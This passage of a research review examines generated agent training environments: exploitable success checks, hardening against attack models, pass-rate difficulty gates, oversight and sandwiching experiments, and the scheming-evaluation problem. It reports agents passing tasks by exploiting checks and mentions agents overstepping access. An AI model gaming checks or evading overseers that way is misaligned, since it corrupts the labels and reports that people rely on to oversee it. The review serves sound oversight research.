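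Both models saw part of the correct fix. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%. The definition is also broad, because two valid fixes can behave differently on inputs the issue doesn't describe. Counting only differences on inputs the issue does describe lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

The first version of Rajan's audit reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4. Three of the 14 tasks it counted turned out to have no exploit, because only the correct fix passed.

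For oversight experiments, it is more useful to know how many ordinary passing episodes are wrong. Rajan estimated this for three collections of episodes that developers had released for training:

| Episodes | Origin of the tasks | Passing solutions examined | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | Bugs injected into real software | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | Real code changes with generated issue descriptions | 485 | 5.4% |
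| Open-SWE-Traces | Mined pull requests | 384 | 2.3% |

The SWE-smith and R2E-Gym figures exclude solutions identical to the reference solution. In all three collections, Rajan ran the agent's solution and the reference solution on the same inputs. Language models then judged whether any differences were real errors, and no person checked those judgments. For SWE-smith, the estimate is 6.4% if two model reviewers must agree and 10.5% if either one is enough.

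Some of these errors occur without any cheating. For two of the nine wrong solutions from Open-SWE-Traces, the tests covered only unrelated changes from the same pull request, so an agent could ignore the reported problem and still pass.

### How well hardening works

Zeng and colleagues also developed a way to make checks harder to exploit. It first moves the check to a separate environment, which receives only the agent's output files. One model then reads the check's code and looks for exploits, and another repairs the weaknesses the first model finds. This search and repair can repeat up to 15 times. Each repair must pass a review, and the repaired check must still accept known correct solutions and allow a fresh agent to solve the task.

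They used relatively weak models for this work and then tested the results against stronger ones. The table gives success rates per attempt for the strongest attacker, Claude Opus 5, before and after hardening:

| Collection | Tasks | Attacks | Attacks with the check's code visible | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 102 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| SETA | 155 | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% | 95.3% → 90.3% |
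| KernelBench, a benchmark of graphics-processor programs | 53 | 93.1% → 0.0% | 98.1% → 81.1% | 98.7% → 98.1% |

The SETA tasks came from a set of tasks already known to be exploitable, so their high starting rate isn't typical of generated tasks. Hardening helped in all three collections, but an attacker who could read the check still succeeded in most attempts.

Hardening can also introduce false rejections. When Zeng and colleagues removed the three safeguards on repairs for Terminal-Bench, honest success fell to 71.2%. The success rate of attacks with the code visible also fell slightly, to 57.5%. A developer who measured only attacks would have preferred the version that rejected more honest work. The smaller drop in honest success on SETA is harder to interpret, because some of the earlier passes may have been wrong.

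### Random and systematic errors

Running a check repeatedly exposes random errors, which can change between runs, but not systematic errors, which give the same wrong verdict every time. Of the 45 benchmark tasks that Yin and colleagues excluded, only one had a check that gave inconsistent results. The other 44 had systematic faults, such as the miscounted skipped tests. The mix differs between collections. Unreliable tests accounted for most of the tasks that Prime Intellect removed from R2E-Gym.

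Systematic errors also tend to affect many episodes of the same task, as the checks that rejected everything did. Suppose an experimenter runs ten episodes on each of 100 tasks. If every label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the share of wrong labels will usually be within about 2 percentage points of 10%. If instead each task's check has a 10% chance of being wrong about all ten episodes, the margin is about 6 points. Running more episodes on the same tasks would narrow the 2-point margin but not the 6-point one, which depends on the number of tasks.

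## How generation shapes task difficulty

Developers usually measure a task's difficulty by a chosen model's pass rate. That rate depends on the model's ability, but also on whether the environment works and whether the success check is correct.

### Easy tasks in complicated wording

When a language model writes a task in a single pass, models of similar ability can usually solve it. Noronha and colleagues call the difficulty of such tasks "largely cosmetic", because convoluted wording doesn't make the underlying problem harder. In *CalibForge*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write terminal tasks and solve each one itself, then checked whether the tasks separated it from the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Only 19% did on the first try. Most of the others failed to separate the models because both passed.

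To compare ways of producing tasks, Noronha and colleagues tested two models on four sets of office tasks. All four sets used the same seven tools, for jobs such as reading documents and looking up contacts. Each model attempted each task eight times. A task counted as easy if the average score was at least 0.8, hard if it was below 0.3, and medium otherwise. The table gives the percentage of tasks in each group:

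| Task set | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6: hard | Medium | Easy | gpt-oss-120b: hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by human experts | 300 | 21.5 | 12.4 | 66.1 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| AWM, after manual review | 217 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 9.0 | 13.0 | 78.0 |
| AutoGym, low settings | 297 | 10.0 | 34.7 | 55.3 | 33.4 | 40.5 | 26.1 |
| AutoGym, high settings | 280 | 39.0 | 10.0 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

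For Claude Opus 4.6, 90% of the AWM tasks were easy, compared with 66.1% of the expert-written ones. The gap was wider for gpt-oss-120b, a weaker open-weight model. AWM's instructions are meant to include every detail the agent needs, which probably explains part of the gap.

The manual review also affected the comparison. Noronha and colleagues generated 300 AWM tasks and removed 83 because of problems with the checks or environments. Agents tend to score low on faulty tasks, so the full 300 would probably have looked harder.

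### What AutoGym changes to make tasks harder

AutoGym plans a task's solution before building its environment. It has separate settings for the task's structure, how much the request leaves out, and how many distractors the environment contains.

The structure settings cover eight patterns in three tiers. In tier 1 tasks, the agent looks up a single fact, such as the status of a project. Tier 2 tasks require a chain of lookups, several filters or a complete list. For example, an agent may have to find who filed the most expense reports before it can name that person's manager. Tier 3 tasks require combining or comparing information from several places, such as finding the vendor whose on-time deliveries fell most in a week and the purchase orders responsible.

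The pipeline also checks that a task requires the skill it is supposed to test. If the skill is collecting every matching record, there must be more matches than a tool returns on one page. Otherwise, an agent could get the full list from the first page.

A number from 0 to 1 controls how much information the request leaves out. In one example, a nursing program has to report its dropout rate to its accreditor, ACEN. At 0.2, the request names the group of students, the accreditor and the topic, but leaves out the 15% limit and the source of the data. At 0.6, it mentions only the dropout numbers for the accreditation response. At 0.9, the whole request is "Are we ready for the ACEN follow-up?" The solution is the same in all three versions, and the environment must contain everything missing from the request.

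This setting can make a task ambiguous as well as hard. When it is set to 0.9, an agent has to guess that "ready" refers to dropout rates. A sensible assistant might instead check the paperwork or ask what the user meant, and would then fail the task.

Distractors include outdated or nearly matching records and files the user isn't allowed to open. AutoGym can also make tools return results in pages or fail at random, but Noronha and colleagues turned this option off for the office tasks.

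| Setting | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of tier 1, 2 and 3 | 50%, 30%, 20% | 10%, 40%, 50% |
| Chance of adding a simpler pattern to a tier 2 or 3 task | 20% | 40% |
| Hidden information | 0–0.5 | 0.3–1.0 |
| Distractors per task | 3–5 | 3–10 |

With the high settings, the share of tasks that were hard for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 10% to 39%. Since all the settings changed together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered most.

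The share of medium tasks fell from 34.7% to 10%, while the share of easy tasks hardly changed. The other 90% of tasks in the harder set were easy or hard, so the model scored consistently high or consistently low on a typical task, although Noronha and colleagues describe the result as a greater concentration of tasks near the limit of the model's ability. Medium tasks are more useful for training because they are more likely to produce both successes and failures.

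### Defects that look like difficulty

The figures for the high settings describe the tasks that remained after three rounds of repair. Before the repairs, the same set looked much harder for Claude Opus 4.6:

| | Tasks | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 350 | 57% (about 200) | 13% (about 46) | 30% (105) |
| After repair | 280 | 39% (about 109) | 10% (28) | 51% (about 143) |

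The number of hard tasks fell by about 90, or 45%. Removing bad tasks can't explain the whole change, because the number of easy tasks rose by about 38 even though the set shrank by 70. Repairs must have made at least that many tasks easy. Some repairs may have simplified sound tasks, for example by adding information that a persistent agent didn't need. Even so, a developer who measured difficulty before the repairs would have greatly overestimated how many hard problems the pipeline had produced.

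Testing a second model helps to separate hard tasks from impossible ones. If any model passes a task and the success check is right, the task is possible. With the high settings, 61% of tasks were easy or medium for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 30% for gpt-oss-120b, so many of the weaker model's low scores came from possible tasks. The comparison can't show whether a task is possible if both models failed it every time. For those tasks, Noronha and colleagues relied on the people who inspected every remaining task.

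AWM's published pass rates come from its original tasks, which had no such review. Wang and colleagues grouped the tasks by the number of tool calls they require:

| Tool calls required | Share of tasks | GPT-5.1 passes | Claude Sonnet 4.5 passes | Neither passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 35.1% | 61.7% | 68.4% | 15.2% |
| 4–6 | 31.5% | 27.0% | 71.8% | 26.2% |
| 7–10 | 15.7% | 11.9% | 63.3% | 36.3% |
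| 11 or more | 17.7% | 3.0% | 31.0% | 69.0% |

They conclude that both models' pass rates fall steadily as tasks get longer. That is true of GPT-5.1, although they note that it sometimes didn't follow the system prompt, which may have lowered its scores. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better on tasks with four to six calls than on the shortest ones, and its pass rate fell sharply only in the group with the longest tasks.

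A limit of 20 steps may explain much of that fall. Tasks in the last group took 17.9 steps on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 exceeded the limit on 13.7% of all tasks. Its failures in the last group make up only about 12% of all tasks, so the limit could account for most of those failures.

Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to run into a bug. If each call had a 2% chance of needing a broken tool, about 6% of three-call tasks and 20% of eleven-call tasks would be impossible.

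Wang and colleagues also interpret the tasks that their agents never solved during training as evidence of genuine difficulty. These made up 27.1% of tasks for the 4B model, 23.7% for the 8B model and 28.2% for the 14B model. But in their own audits of AWM, they estimated that defects blocked 11.5% to 14% of tasks. If that estimate holds for the training tasks, and no blocked task ever received a pass, about 40% to 60% of the never-solved tasks were impossible.

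"Never" also covers only about 30 attempts per task on average, even over the maximum of 96 training steps. Each step used 64 of the 3,315 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. The 14B model trained for only 32 steps, so it tried at most 2,048 of the tasks.

Other pipelines estimate difficulty without running a model. Li and colleagues' survey of environment engineering lists measures such as the number of steps, tools, stored records or lines of code. These are easy to compute and don't depend on any one model, but the results from AWM show that they can be a poor guide to difficulty. The day spa task is another example, since three versions of it have very different pass rates even though their reference solutions are the same length.

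### The day spa's five tiers

Prime Intellect found it much easier to make a trivial task gradually harder than to write a hard one in one step. Its pipeline starts with the task about Sarah's massage and extends it four times. At each tier, the writing model uses one or more of nine methods, such as adding records, budgets, irrelevant tools or spelling mistakes. GPT-5-mini then attempts the new version 20 times. If its pass rate falls outside the tier's target range, the writing model revises the task and tries again. A solver gate is a rule like this one, which accepts a task only if a chosen model's pass rate falls within a set range.

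| Tier | Target pass rate | GPT-5-mini | GLM-5.1 | Tools | Steps in reference solution | Database entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0 | 80–100% | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| t1 | 60–80% | 75% | 100% | 7 | 6 | 26 |
| t2 | 40–60% | 55% | 66% | 7 | 8 | 97 |
| t3 | 20–40% | 35% | 10% | 12 | 8 | 122 |
| t4 | 0–20% | 20% | 22% | 12 | 8 | 184 |

In t2, a customer wants a facial for sensitive skin, a gentle massage and a manicure within a budget. No therapist or room can be used twice. In nearly all of its failures, GLM-5.1 chose a massage that is known for gentle, flowing movements but is listed in the database as medium pressure. It relied on general knowledge about massages instead of checking the record.

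In t4, Mia, who is pregnant, asks for similar treatments in a message full of misspellings. She wants soft pressure and therapists rated at least 4.7, and has $210 to spend. The spa offers a "Prenatal Massage", but its pressure is medium. The accepted answer is the "Couples Massage", which is light and costs $87. Most of GLM-5.1's failures came from booking the prenatal massage. Prime Intellect treats this as a mistake, and the pressure field does contradict Mia's request. Still, a real customer booking for one person might be surprised to get a couples massage, so part of the difficulty comes from an answer that people could reasonably dispute.

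GPT-5-mini's pass rates all fall within their targets, but this is weak evidence that the tiers are well calibrated. Prime Intellect labels the rates as averages over 50 attempts, yet exact rates of 75%, 55% and 35% are impossible with 50 attempts and possible with 20. The rates are therefore probably the same results used to accept the tasks.

GLM-5.1's results are less orderly. It passed t3 only 10% of the time, compared with 35% for GPT-5-mini, although it is the stronger model across the whole corpus. When a weaker model does better, the task may be flawed. Meng and colleagues' pipeline checks for leaked answers, random behavior or misleading wording whenever their weaker model passes a task and the stronger one fails.

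Across all 1,040 domains, the averages are smoother:

| Tier | Target pass rate | GPT-5-mini | GLM-5.1 | Tools | Steps in reference solution | Database entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0 | 80–100% | 92.8% | 96.1% | 6.3 | 2.5 | 10 |
| t1 | 60–80% | 75.7% | 92.8% | 9.0 | 8.7 | 23 |
| t2 | 40–60% | 60.1% | 89.5% | 11.4 | 13.3 | 240 |
| t3 | 20–40% | 40.7% | 86.3% | 13.4 | 17.2 | 323 |
| t4 | 0–20% | 25.1% | 79.2% | 14.9 | 20.5 | 437 |

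The tiers put the tasks in roughly the same order of difficulty for GPT-5-mini and GLM-5.1, but at the top tier GPT-5-mini passes 25.1% of the time and GLM-5.1 passes 79.2%. GLM-5.1's median pass rate at that tier is 98%, so it almost always passes at least half of the tasks, and its failures come mostly from a minority of them. Prime Intellect concludes that GLM-5.1 has little to gain from training on this version of the corpus and plans to use a stronger model for the gate.

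The difficulty of AutoGym's 92 tasks about dates and schedules also depends on the chosen model. Noronha and colleagues built them around mistakes that gpt-oss-120b had made. About 59% of the tasks were easy for that model, compared with 89% for Claude Opus 4.6.

### How chance affects solver gates

GPT-5-mini's averages for the top three tiers are slightly above their target ranges, although Prime Intellect describes them as within range. An average above the range means at least some tasks are easier than intended, though chance may partly explain the high averages.

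Suppose GPT-5-mini's true pass rate on a task is 50%, and the target is 20% to 40%. In 20 attempts, the task meets the target if the model passes between four and eight times. The probability is

P(4 ≤ X ≤ 8) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.5²⁰, for k = 4 to 8, which is about 0.25.

A task that is too easy, with a true pass rate of 50%, has a one-in-four chance of acceptance on a test of 20 attempts. If the writer makes changes that don't affect the true pass rate and tries again, the chance of acceptance within three tries is about 58%. Fresh attempts at the accepted task will tend to bring its measured pass rate back to about 50%. Using 50 attempts would reduce the chance of a wrong acceptance on each try to about 10%, at two and a half times the cost.

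The problem is greater in CalibForge, which gives each model only one attempt per round. In the version that produced most of its 5,431 tasks, the stronger model must pass and the weaker one must fail. Otherwise, the pipeline revises the task and tests it again, for up to 50 rounds. It eventually kept 96% of the candidates.

That figure may overstate how well the revisions worked. Suppose the stronger model's true pass rate is 90% and the weaker one's is 79%. The required result, in which the stronger model passes and the weaker one fails, would then occur by chance in 19% of rounds (0.90 × 0.21), which matches the share of tasks that met the requirement on the first try. Without any revisions, 65% of such tasks would meet it within five rounds and 98% within twenty, compared with the actual figures of 54% and 93%.

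Training results provide better evidence. Meng and colleagues trained the same model separately on solutions to four sets of 1,300 tasks and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It scored 30.7% after training on tasks that had passed this gate, and 29.2% when the gate instead required at least one of three different models to pass and at least one to fail. It scored 17.6% without a gate, and 24.0% when the writer got feedback from one model but had no target to meet. The gates seem to select or produce more useful training tasks on average, even if the result for any single task is unreliable. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that repeated attempts would be more reliable.

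### Tasks beyond the solver's reach

Many gates require at least one success, to show that a task is possible. If a model's true pass rate on a task is p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a gate keeps only tasks that the model solves at least once, a task it solves 1% of the time has an 18% chance of passing with 20 attempts and a 6% chance with six. A task the model can't solve at all has no chance of passing, so the gate removes tasks that only a stronger model could solve along with those that are broken.

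Stricter gates remove more of the hard tasks. *Agent-World* requires at least two successes in five attempts. A task with a 50% pass rate meets that requirement 81% of the time, and one with a 10% pass rate meets it 8% of the time. Yet ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro solved most of the finished tasks only once in ten attempts. One possible explanation is that the pipeline made tasks harder after the gate, by lengthening the sequences of tool calls and removing clues from the instructions. If so, a success on the earlier version wouldn't show that the final one was solvable.

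Fu and colleagues also set an upper limit, keeping only coding tasks that GLM-4.7 had solved once or twice in four attempts. The excluded tasks include some that were too easy, some that were broken and some that were too hard for GLM-4.7.

Dropping the requirement for a success has the opposite problem, because it can let defective tasks through. The day spa's top tier accepts pass rates down to zero. If a check enforces an unstated rule, the reference solution can't reveal it. Every attempt might then fail, and the task would count as suitably hard. *Skill2Env* (2026), a pipeline that builds tasks around agents' skills, has a similar weakness in its hardening step. The step revises tasks that score above a threshold and keeps the rest, so it would also keep a task that scored low because of a defect.

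For problems with an adjustable difficulty level, developers can look at how a model's pass rate changes with the level. The pipeline in *ReSyn* (2026), which generates reasoning problems, tests a model at five levels and keeps an environment only if the pass rate falls significantly as the level rises. This test would reject a generator whose problems were all impossible, since the pass rate would be zero at every level, but it would also reject a generator of sound problems that were all too hard for the model.

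When a pipeline keeps only tasks that models have solved, giving the models hints can let it include tasks they could not solve alone. In *Agent World Model in the Wild*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated 341 tasks that combine websites, software tools and files on a simulated personal computer. Agents based on three open-weight models attempted each task six times, three with a hint and three without. The pipeline kept a task if at least one attempt succeeded, unless all three attempts without a hint did. The agents succeeded 21.3% of the time without hints and 45.6% with them.

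A success with a hint shows that the environment works and the check can accept an agent's solution, even if no agent solved the task without help. This let the pipeline keep tasks that are hard for much stronger models. GPT-6-Astra's single-attempt pass rate was about 60% on the 33 tasks reserved for testing, and nine of them remained unsolved after eight attempts. However, a hint may supply a requirement that the instruction should have stated, so success with a hint is weaker evidence than unaided success that the instruction is adequate.

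### Hard to do and hard to judge

A pass rate measures how hard a task is for the agent. An oversight experiment also depends on how hard the finished episode is to judge, meaning how often an overseer gives the wrong verdict.

Several of the methods that make the day spa harder for an agent barely affect the overseer. Mia's misspellings are easy to read past, and an overseer can ignore tools that the agent never used. The agent has to search more when the database is larger, but the overseer only has to look up the treatments the agent booked. If the customer asks for the cheapest option, though, the overseer has to rule out all the others.

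Hidden information can make both the agent's task and the overseer's job harder. An overseer who sees only the question about ACEN has to work out what "ready" means and find the 15% limit before judging the answer. If the experimenter gives the overseer the full specification, the overseer can skip most of that work, while the agent's task and pass rate stay the same.

The way an agent fails also affects how well a task tests oversight. An overseer needs little skill to reject an episode in which the agent runs out of steps halfway through the task. But if an agent books a prenatal massage because of a mistaken assumption, the booking looks like good service, and an overseer who makes the same assumption will approve it. Two tasks with a 20% pass rate can therefore be very different tests of oversight if one produces obvious failures and the other produces plausible ones.

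In one task from Wang, Wu and colleagues, an agent must choose between two surge protectors with identical specifications. The right one has a white body and a digital display, which only the product photos show. None of the three attempts without a hint completed the whole task. An overseer who knows which photo to look at can still check this choice in seconds, but the check is impossible from a text record alone.

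The same pipeline also favors tasks that are easy to judge. It requires the success check and two model judges to agree on all six attempts, and revises the check and scoring criteria if they don't. On a later sample of 100 episodes, three model judges each agreed with the check 92% to 95% of the time, even though agents often fail these tasks. The filter makes the outcome labels more believable, but it also tends to remove the tasks that would reveal an overseer's weaknesses, where a judge was wrong and the check was right.

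CalibForge requires that a stronger model pass a task and a weaker one fail it. This rule looks more promising for oversight because it resembles sandwiching, in that an experimenter could use the stronger model as the agent and the weaker one as the overseer. However, a model that can't do a task may still be able to judge the result, just as someone who can't solve a pair of equations can check proposed values of x and y by substituting them. To select episodes that are hard to judge, a gate would have to measure the overseer's error rate, using several verdicts on each episode and an outcome label reliable enough to show which verdicts were wrong.

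## Which tasks are left out because a program cannot check them

Outcomes are easiest to label reliably when a program can inspect the result, so most pipelines favor tasks that end in a changed database or a saved file. This affects which subjects the environments cover. Pipelines also drop tasks for reasons unrelated to checking, and some work that looks excluded still appears in a reduced form.

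### What AWM excludes

AWM prefers applications built around creating, reading, updating and deleting records, mainly because a model can convincingly fake their content rather than because a program can check the tasks. Under the instructions Wang and colleagues gave the model, prices, orders and short messages pass this test, while long articles and an AI assistant's replies fail it. Some services pass in part, so a copy of YouTube can have playlists and comments but no actual videos. An agent could sort the videos listed there by title, but not by what happens in them.

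The design also excludes other tasks. Agents work only through tools, so no task can depend on clicking a button or opening a page. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents get no direct training in access control because every task starts after login, and that an over-eager agent could read data without authorization or make irreversible changes. An overseer should catch this kind of behavior.

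AWM also has no requests that an agent should refuse. Such tasks are hard to check by program because a correct refusal normally leaves the database unchanged, and pipelines usually require a success check to fail on the untouched database. A refusal task can meet that requirement only if the check also examines what the agent said. AWM's training also penalizes agents that decline to use the tools. After training, the 8B model's score on the hallucination part of BFCLv3 fell from 76.4 to 70.8, though the 4B and 14B models' scores barely changed.

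The ban on information retrieval rules out searching the web, but an agent may still have to look something up in the application's own database. Having a database does not guarantee that a program can check the result. For example, one sample task in AWM's instructions is to rewrite a LinkedIn profile as a concise three-paragraph summary that highlights business impact. A program can count the paragraphs, but a person or a model has to decide whether they highlight business impact.

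### Live websites and replicas

Fara-1.5 divides tasks between live websites and replicas mainly by what an agent can safely attempt. On live sites, Awadallah and colleagues don't let agents create accounts, post messages or complete purchases. If an agent asks the simulated user a question that would lead to such a step, the pipeline stops the episode and discards it. The replicas allow these actions but also include tasks that only look something up.

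Awadallah and colleagues prefer to use replicas for tasks that can be done on them, partly because the labels are more accurate, but replica episodes make up 12.8% of the training data, compared with 60.0% for web episodes. On live sites, language models do the scoring, and the pipeline accepts scores of at least 0.8. If the pipeline had required access to the database, it would have excluded most of the data and lost the variety of the open web.

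### Starting from the goal

OpenComputer's pipeline first proposes goals, then discards those that are trivial, too short or too linear, and those for which it can't easily create coherent starting files. It then extends its checking commands to fit the remaining goals.

Wei and colleagues left 17 tasks out of their final set of 1,000 because each had a requirement that a program couldn't fully verify. Such requirements typically concern appearance. In the diagram editor Draw.io, for example, a program can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist, but may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the right boxes.

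The small count of seventeen probably understates how much selection takes place. When Wei and colleagues look for gaps in an application's coverage, they prioritize those that can be checked reliably. The wording of a task can also remove the part that is hard to judge. The MuseScore task is nominally to arrange a piano piece for four instruments, but the instruction has the agent copy the piano melody for the violin and specifies every note for the viola and cello, so the agent makes no musical decisions.

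Other tasks keep the difficult part, but the program does not check it. In one, the agent must create four recipes, with ingredients and instructions, in the note-taking program Obsidian. Wei and colleagues list representative checks for this task, which cover folders, links, tags and the number of notes. A recipe with the wrong ingredients would pass all of them. Counting the subjects in a collection therefore overstates its range, because a task about cooking may test only whether the agent can organize files.

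### Lists of criteria and model judges

AutoGym still relies partly on language models to grade open-ended answers, and Noronha and colleagues call removing them an open problem. Rules check exact values, selected records and whether the agent fell for a trap. One model then judges how the agent worked, a second compares the agent's answer with the computed one, and a third combines their findings into a score between 0 and 1. A wrong answer can earn partial credit if the method was sound, and a right answer loses some if the method was poor. An experimenter who wants to know only whether the answer was right would need the second model's verdict separately.

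*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, covers professional work more extensively. Its pipeline, WorkForge, starts with experts' descriptions of how they do their jobs. It then collects real files, records facts about them, and uses those facts to write each task and its criteria. The 16,665 tasks cover 40 fields and average 42 files and 22 criteria each.

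In one task, the agent is a strategist at an investment firm who must recommend which stock-market factors to invest in, and in which regions. A factor is a pattern in returns, such as small companies outperforming large ones. The agent is given 297 data files and must produce slides, a workbook and a cleaned dataset.

Programs check 8 of the 23 criteria, including whether the workbook opens and contains data and whether the agent gives the correct starting date for the emerging-markets figures. A language model judges the other 15, including whether the agent compared regions over the same period and treated the code −99.99 as a missing value. A program could search the cleaned dataset for −99.99, so the split depends partly on how the pipeline assigns criteria. The model also judges whether the recommendation is consistent with the evidence, but nobody can yet check whether the investments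 will do well.

If the model gives criterion v a score s_v from 0 to 10, and there are n such criteria, the judged part of the result is

S = (1/n) × Σ (s_v / 10).

All 15 criteria count equally. If the agent mixes annual returns into its monthly averages, it gets 0 for that criterion. With full marks for the other 14, it still scores 14/15, or 0.93, even though the mistake could invalidate every average in the briefing.

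The Tencent and Fudan team compared the two kinds of check by training the same model on three sets of 1,000 episodes, keeping only episodes that scored at least 0.7. On the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, the model scored 15.6 when the team selected episodes by the language model's scores, 14.9 when it used the programs' scores, and 22.1 when it used the average of the two. The two kinds of check seem to catch different faults, though training results are only indirect evidence about the labels. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* acknowledges that experts have done little to calibrate the criteria.

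### Hidden state and the visible record

Two questions about checking are easy to confuse. One is whether the experimenter can establish the result from hidden state, such as a database or a file that the overseer doesn't see. The other is whether the overseer can establish it from the record of the episode, meaning the instruction, the agent's actions and whatever the environment returned or displayed. All four combinations occur:

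| | The record is enough for the overseer | The record is not enough for the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden state is enough for the experimenter** | An agent summarizes the bids on an auction item. The full list of bids is in the record and in the database. | An agent types "alpha beta" into one spreadsheet cell instead of using two. The screenshots look right, but the file shows the mistake. |
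| **Hidden state is not enough for the experimenter** | An agent must ask permission before placing an order. The record shows whether it asked, but the database shows only the order. | An agent recommends an investment. Neither the files nor the record can show whether the advice is good. |

The auction example comes from Wang and colleagues, and the spreadsheet example from Wei and colleagues, who also measured how much the hidden state helps. The checking programs matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 completed desktop episodes, while a language model that read the agent's actions and selected screenshots matched them on 95. Small visual details caused some of the model's errors. In others, the decisive evidence was an error message that had scrolled out of view in a terminal.

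The permission example is based on the rules that Awadallah and colleagues apply to irreversible actions. They distinguish eight situations, depending on whether the user has authorized the action, specified the task fully and supplied the necessary personal details. A language model uses the instruction and the screenshots to decide which situation applies, and the pipeline rejects an episode if the agent should have asked first and didn't. A program could check whether the agent sent the user a question, but someone has to read the question to see whether it asked for permission. The label is then based on the same evidence as the overseer's verdict.

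Requiring a program to check the final state favors tasks in the top row of the table. The experimenter can move one of these tasks to the other column by changing what the overseer sees. For example, an overseer who gets the spreadsheet file as well as the screenshots can easily find the misplaced word.

### The objection from research work

The work that most needs oversight may belong in the bottom right of the table. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) considers a plan to have AI agents research whether the next generation of agents is safe. They would estimate the probability that the new agent is scheming, meaning it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective.

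A task is crisp if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as saying whether a photo contains a bus. Others are dangerous because human judgment of them is systematically flawed, so training on human approval teaches agents to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. In many fields later experiments expose such mistakes, but here the first sign of one could be the release of a dangerous system.

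One of these tasks is deciding what a test on a harmless model implies about a powerful one. Another is combining pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. Suppose the odds that a new agent is safe start out even, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the agent is safe as if it is unsafe. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety rise to 2¹⁰ to 1, leaving about a 0.1% chance that the agent is unsafe. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption and together reveal no more than one of them would, the odds are only 2 to 1 and the chance is 33%. Treating the papers as independent would then badly understate the risk, even if each paper were correct within its stated limits.

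An overseer who can spot a misplaced word in a spreadsheet may still not notice when an agent weighs evidence badly. Existing collections leave out tasks that test for this, but tasks that a program can check still matter for research. An overseer who misses a bug in an experiment's code will misjudge the experiment, however well they weigh evidence.

Some features of fuzzy work can also be checked against known answers. In one AutoGym task, a school's on-time rate for special-education evaluations is 72.7% in the district's official records but 88.0% in a misleading second spreadsheet. A pipeline could generate ten reports that all copy the second spreadsheet and test whether an overseer treats them as ten sources or one. The experimenter would know the right answer is one because the pipeline created the copies. Bowkis and colleagues similarly propose testing agents' predictions on sets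 of correlated events.

### Whether crisp tasks can stand in

The usual reply to the objection is that a task with a clear right answer becomes hard to supervise if the overseer lacks the tools or information to check it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues created this situation by giving a calculator to the agent but not to the judge. An experimenter could likewise withhold the database or the hidden tests from the overseer and still know the true result.

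Withholding information makes the overseer ignorant but doesn't reproduce flawed judgment. An overseer without the database knows what is missing and can ask the agent to quote the relevant record. A method that encourages such requests would do well in the experiment but would help much less with the ten papers, because an overseer could read all of them and still not recognize the assumption they share.

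Breaking a problem into parts could look more effective than it is for the same reason. The parts of a crisp task are usually crisp too, and they fit together in a known way. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some parts of a fuzzy task still need judgment, and that existing oversight methods have no good way to recombine uncertain answers that are correlated.

Two kinds of stand-in task keep more of the difficulty of work that a program cannot check. The first is work that only experts can judge, as in sandwiching. The second is research problems whose solutions appeared after the agent's training data ends. Both kinds have answers that are already known or that experts can supply, but they are harder to produce in bulk than tasks a program can check.

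Generated tasks are better stand-ins for tasks a program cannot check when an overseer with full access still tends to judge them wrongly. The day spa's prenatal massage is a possible example, since an overseer who can see the database may still approve it for a pregnant customer. However, pointing the overseer to the pressure field corrects the mistake at once, and no single field would settle a question such as what ten papers imply about scheming.

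In discussing how to train agents, Bowkis and colleagues warn that nobody can directly measure whether success on a stand-in task carries over to a task whose results nobody can evaluate. The same problem applies to oversight methods, but an experimenter can compare several methods on tasks that a program can check and again on less clear-cut work that experts have judged. If the methods rank differently, results from the program-checked tasks are a poor basis for choosing a method to supervise research.

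## How varied generated environments are and whether training on them transfers

A collection can only cover subjects where success can be checked. Within those subjects, a pipeline can still produce the same application many times under different names. An overseer who has learned to judge one copy can probably judge the others, so an experiment with thousands of tasks may test oversight on far fewer distinct cases.

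### Four measures of variety

Wang and colleagues converted each AWM environment's description, database design and tool list into an embedding, a list of numbers that is closer to those of texts with similar meanings. The average distance between the environments' embeddings stayed about the same as the collection grew to 1,000 environments, which they interpret as a sign that later environments added new content.

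An average can hide many close pairs, though. The pipeline's near-duplicate filter has a cosine similarity threshold of 0.85, where 1 is the maximum. In a random sample of 100 scenarios from the finished collection, three are pet-sitting services: PawSitter Network & Booking Hub, SitBuddy Pet Sitting & Home Visit Marketplace, and WalkLoop Pet Sitting Network. Two more schedule volunteer shifts. If the sample is typical, the whole collection has about 30 pet-sitting services.

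Embedding distance also ignores quality. Wang and colleagues ran their pipeline with three different models and measured the average distance between environments in a set of 100 from each. It was 0.34 for GPT-5, 0.31 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.35 for Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5's environments were the most varied by this measure, even though every one of them had bugs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the variety comes from the pipeline's design rather than the model. But each figure compares one model's environments only with each other, so the three figures would look the same if all three models had written nearly identical collections.

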